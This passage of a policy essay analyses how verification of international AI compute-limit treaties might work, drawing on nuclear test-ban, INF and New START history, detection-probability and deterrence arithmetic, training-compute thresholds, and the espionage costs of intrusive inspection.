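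A simplified calculation gives similar results. Suppose there are 60 unexplained earthquakes a year, sensors detect every test, and the verifier chooses events to inspect at random. Suppose also that an inspection of a real test succeeds 25% of the time, because inspectors search the right area half the time and find evidence in half of those cases.

| Inspections per year | Chance of exposing a single test | Chance of exposing a series of six |
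|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1% | 7% |
| 7 | 3% | 15% |
| 20 | 8% | 38% |

Seven inspections are about twice as likely as three to detect cheating, but both probabilities are far below the 90% that designers of AI treaties usually aim for.

The United States hoped to do better than choosing suspicious events to inspect at random. William Foster, who led the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought intelligence might eliminate as many as half of them, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the File* (1963). The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1963) objected that if the United States did not treat Arctic tremors as suspicious, the Soviet Union would test there. They had never approved fewer than 12 to 20 inspections, a range based on visiting 20% of suspicious events. At a White House meeting that February, McNamara said that six inspections, or eight to ten, would be enough to rule out a significant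 test, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, February 19* (1963).

A Soviet diplomat had argued in January that Washington's earlier quota must have had no foundation, since Washington had been willing to halve it (State Department, *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*). The diplomat had a point, although a government that wants a treaty can accept more risk without having miscalculated the risk. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes both sides' numbers as political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept.

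Some officials defended low inspection quotas by arguing that secret underground tests could not alter the military balance. Smith replied that if this was true, there was no need for inspections at all.

One solution is to distinguish small violations from large ones. Foster's staff thought that the Soviet Union could probably get away with one or perhaps a few small tests, but that a meaningful series would risk discovery. The Joint Chiefs answered that weapons designers could study most of the important scientific principles with tests below three kilotons, many of which the sensors would miss. The two sides therefore disagreed about which violations mattered as well as the chance of catching them.

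### Cheating that matters, caught in time

Later American governments built their standard for verification around this distinction. Paul Nitze, who negotiated the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in the 1980s, called verification "effective" if the United States could detect a militarily significant violation early enough to respond and deny the other side the benefit. New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification* quotes this definition. *SALT II*, an earlier paper in the CIA's archive, calls much the same standard "adequate". It accepts that some departures from the rules will go unnoticed, as long as the United States gets timely warning of anything strategically significant.

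The standard depends on the size of the violation, the time available and the possible responses rather than on a fixed percentage, and a strength in one can make up for a weakness in another. Fetter (1998), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, argues that nobody can say in general whether one hidden warhead or a hundred would be significant, or whether a day or a year of warning would be enough. Fetter thinks fairly weak verification might do if states were able and willing to punish violators, or if cheating brought only a short-lived advantage. The Foreign Service Journal (2009) adds the other party's record of compliance to these factors.

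A standard this flexible lets other motives influence disputes about verification. According to the preface to Krass's 1985 book on verification, these disputes often conceal disagreement about whether arms control is desirable at all.

The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, describes this arrangement, which ended in 2001. According to later US intelligence statements, Russia began testing a banned cruise missile in the late 2000s. The United States publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014 and left the treaty in 2019, while Russia denied the charge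 throughout.

Baker finds that the strongest verification systems for nuclear arms control, including the INF Treaty's, had no known major failures, and lists a banned type of missile among the violations they detected. This record can include only violations that somebody discovered. Inspections had ended by the time the missile was tested, so national intelligence must have detected it. The result is mixed by Nitze's definition, because the United States found the missile but five years of protest did not make Russia give it up. In a working paper for the Deep Cuts arms control commission, Edward Ifft calls the response to violations probably the weakest part of verification regimes, and cites North Korea, Iraq and Iran.

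New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. It allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons, where inspectors could count the warheads on a chosen missile. If one side had secretly added a warhead to 50 of its 500 missiles, checking ten missiles at random would have given a 65% chance of finding at least one of the 50.

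American military leaders could accept odds like these because they did not think a few extra warheads would matter. Defense Secretary Robert Gates told the Senate that Russia would be unable to achieve "militarily significant cheating", according to the Associated Press (2010). A longer version of the story on Fox News explains that if Russia exceeded the limits, the United States could put its submarines and bombers on higher alert and load them with extra warheads. The Senate still made the president certify every year that the United States would have timely warning of a Russian breakout. Barack Obama gave the first certification in the White House's *Message to the Senate on the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (2011).

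Critics returned to Smith's question. The administration had warned that without the treaty's inspections the military would have to plan for the worst. The Heritage Foundation's *Senate Must Scrutinize Deeply Flawed New START Verification Measures* asked why that would be necessary if Russian cheating would have so little effect. A reasonable answer is that cheating would have little effect partly because inspections would keep it small. Without them, the United States would have had to allow for hundreds of extra warheads instead of a few dozen.

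Gates's argument is hard to apply to AI because it relied on submarines that were already at sea. An AI treaty has no obvious equivalent, except that the other parties could also resume training. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a treaty that lets existing chips keep running. They acknowledge a related concern, that a country that openly broke the agreement might need little time to build a dangerous model.

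For example, a state might expel the inspectors and seize 1 million monitored H100s. If each chip can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second and runs at 40% utilisation, they could complete a training run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in 29 days. The other parties would know at once, so the detection probability would be 100%, but they would have only a month to stop the training run. If the parties had instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, Scher and colleagues estimate that rebuilding could take a decade or more.

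### When cheating stops being worthwhile

Detection can also prevent violations by making them a bad bet. Suppose that a state gains *G* if it cheats and nobody finds out, and loses *L* if the others catch it in time, both compared with complying. If the detection probability is *P*, the expected value of cheating is (1 − *P*)*G* − *PL*. This is negative when

$$P>\frac{G}{G+L}$$

Suppose a state wants to train a model slightly above the treaty's limit. The advantage would last a few months and be worth 10 units to the state. If the other parties caught it, it would lose trade and imported chips worth 40. Cheating is unattractive if the detection probability is above 10/50, or 20%, which even a fairly weak regime could achieve.

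Now suppose the state expects the violation to give it a decisive lead in AI, which it values at 1,000. With the same penalty, the detection probability has to exceed 1,000/1,040, or 96%. If the state values the lead at 10,000, the threshold rises to 99.6%. The parties could raise the penalty instead, but to bring the threshold back down to 20%, the penalty would have to be four times the value of the lead. A threat on that scale may not be credible, especially if the violator expects to be too powerful to punish once it has the lead.

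The formula also assumes that the others always respond. If they respond to only a share *r* of the violations they detect, and the violator otherwise keeps its gain, then *P* multiplied by *r* has to exceed *G*/(*G* + *L*). In the first example, a 50% chance of a response raises the required detection probability from 20% to 40%. In the example with a prize of 1,000, a 95% chance of a response is too low even with perfect detection, because the product has to reach 96%. Late detection has the same effect. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, states tend not to demand inspections of a suspect backed by a great power, which is one reason to expect *r* to be below 1. In an AI treaty, the suspect might be a great power itself.

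Deterrence depends on what the violator believes. A government that wrongly thinks the checks are weak may cheat even when they are strong, and a government that suspects its rival of cheating has more to gain by doing the same. Beliefs can also discourage cheating. Scher and colleagues argue that superintelligence could cause human extinction if anyone builds it before researchers know how to align it with human interests. A leader convinced of this would place little value on building it first.

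As with Huber's satellite inspections, a regime that deters cheating may still give the verifier little assurance that no one is cheating. With a 20% detection probability and no false alarms, a year without an alarm lowers the verifier's credence in cheating only from 10% to 8.2%. For further assurance, the verifier would have to rely on its estimates of *G* and *L*, which it cannot inspect.

### Where AI proposals set their limits

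The usual reply to the problem of a decisive lead is that a small hidden project could not gain one. Foster made this argument about a few small nuclear tests, and Plan A makes it about AI, expecting a covert project to need more than a decade. Whether the argument holds depends on how much computing the dangerous activity takes.

Proposals differ widely on how much training compute should trigger regulation. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists earlier suggestions for regulating training above 10<sup>21</sup>, 10<sup>23</sup>, 10<sup>24</sup> and 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Of the eight more recent proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four give numbers: the draft by Scher and colleagues, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre.

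| Proposal | Training banned above (FLOP) | Training licensed or monitored above (FLOP) | Hardware licensed or monitored above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10<sup>24</sup> | 10<sup>22</sup> | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10<sup>25</sup> | Not given | Not given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10<sup>27</sup> | 10<sup>25</sup> | 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second (about 100 H100s) |
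| Aguirre | 10<sup>27</sup> | 10<sup>25</sup> | 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per second (about 1,000 H100s) |

Miotti and Aguirre also set absolute limits on hardware, equivalent to roughly 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. Scher and colleagues add a lower ban threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP for further training of an existing model.

A thousandfold difference in the limit changes how much undetected cheating a treaty can tolerate. The next table shows how long a hidden cluster would take to reach each limit, again at 40% utilisation and assuming the chips can divide the work perfectly.

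| Hidden H100s | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 7.9 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 9.5 months | 7.9 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 9.5 months |

A verifier that misses 10,000 chips has years to find them before they can complete a forbidden run if the limit is 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, but only three days if the limit is 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, even if it covers the same share of chips in both cases.

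A party that breaks the limit would not necessarily gain an advantage, however. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train and gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>. Anyone can already download both models, and a secret run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP with the same methods would probably produce a weaker one. The limit is low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because Scher and colleagues expect better algorithms to get more capability from each FLOP. A treaty with such a safety margin could tolerate some violations of its limit, but the parties would have to agree on the size of that margin, which is unknown.

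A low limit also makes verification harder, because small hidden sites are difficult to find. Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis covers detection but not what response would deter a violator.

### Better algorithms and the hidden remainder

A limit on undetected computing would have to tighten each year to keep restricting the same capabilities. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which found that the computing needed to train a model of a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a verifier would have to cut the minimum size of the clusters it monitors to a third of the previous year's.

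Suppose that a dangerous model takes 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP when a treaty begins, and that progress continues at this rate.

| Years after the start | FLOP needed | H100s needed to train it in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10<sup>27</sup> | 322,000 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 35,700 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 3,970 |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 441 |
| 9 | 5.1 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 16 |

At the start, a hidden stock of 10,000 H100s could do about 3% of the run in 90 days. Four years later, the same chips could do the whole run two and a half times in the same time. After nine years, the run would fit on the 16 H100s that Scher and colleagues allow outside monitored sites, which cost about $500,000 in 2025.

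A covert project can finish sooner by waiting for better algorithms. If it starts the run immediately on 10,000 H100s, it needs 7.9 years. If it waits two years, the run takes less than eleven months, and the project finishes after about 2.9 years in total. Dividing today's compute requirement by the number of hidden chips therefore greatly overestimates how long a hidden project would need.

Scher and colleagues respond by proposing to restrict research as well as chips. If a research ban slowed progress from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.2 a year, the covert project's best plan would take about 7.5 years. But the ban would need its own verification, for which they suggest interviews, whistleblower programs and intelligence work. They think it helps that probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. They give no probability of catching secret research,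 which leaves far less physical evidence than a data center.

The factor of three is also an average, and progress is uneven. Ho and colleagues estimated that a single invention, the transformer (the design behind today's language models), cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2. That equals about two years of ordinary progress, and another such jump could come with little warning. Daley adds that models can gain abilities by doing more computing when they answer a question, which leaves no new training run for a verifier to find. Even if progress held steady at a factor of three a year, a limit that the parties review every two years would be nine times too high by each review.

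### Why more assurance can be harder to get

Daley argues that more intrusive inspection can be self-defeating. Such inspection is the obvious remedy if a decisive lead pushes the required detection probability towards certainty and better algorithms make smaller violations matter.

The argument concerns a hypothetical agreement requiring the United States and China to declare any training run above a certain size before it starts. To check compliance, a monitor might ask for chip inventories, network traffic and records of use. The same data could show how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are, and which sites do military work. Even a series of reports limited to whether the state complied might reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments. The inspected state also has to consider what a rival's future AI systems could extract from data stored today.

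A state that fears espionage restricts access, which leaves the other side less certain that it is complying. Domestic opponents of the treaty then point to that uncertainty and demand a higher standard. Meeting that standard would take more intrusive monitoring, which increases the fear of espionage again. Better analysis tools don't necessarily help, because tools that detect more violations also reveal more secrets.

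The test-ban talks fit this pattern fairly well. Khrushchev said that more than three inspections a year would amount to spying. American opponents of a ban emphasised that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Daley accepts that the method was real but notes that its practical importance depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and containment, and each camp chose the ones that suited it.

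The INF Treaty is a partial counterexample, since each government let foreign inspectors live outside one of its missile factories for years. But those inspectors mostly had to check what left the factory. An AI verifier has to learn something about what happens inside a data center that may serve customers, researchers and the armed forces at once.

Daley proposes two ways to slow the cycle. The first is to design monitoring so that the inspected state can check what information leaves the site and what happens to it afterwards. Early work has measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody has shown that this works for a whole regime against a hostile state. The second is to have a jointly trusted panel test possible ways of cheating and publish its conclusions with their margins of error, so that opponents cannot present every imaginable trick as proof that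 a treaty is unverifiable. The Group of Scientific Experts is a precedent, since it developed and tested methods that later went into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but its work took two decades and AI negotiators are unlikely to have that long.

Daley acknowledges that the argument describes a mechanism without measuring its strength, so it does not show how much secrecy governments would have to give up for a given gain in detection. The argument also assumes that both governments want warning of each other's progress enough to accept some monitoring. That is plausible if neither expects a lead to last. If one of them expects its lead to become permanent, it has little reason to join, even with better verification.
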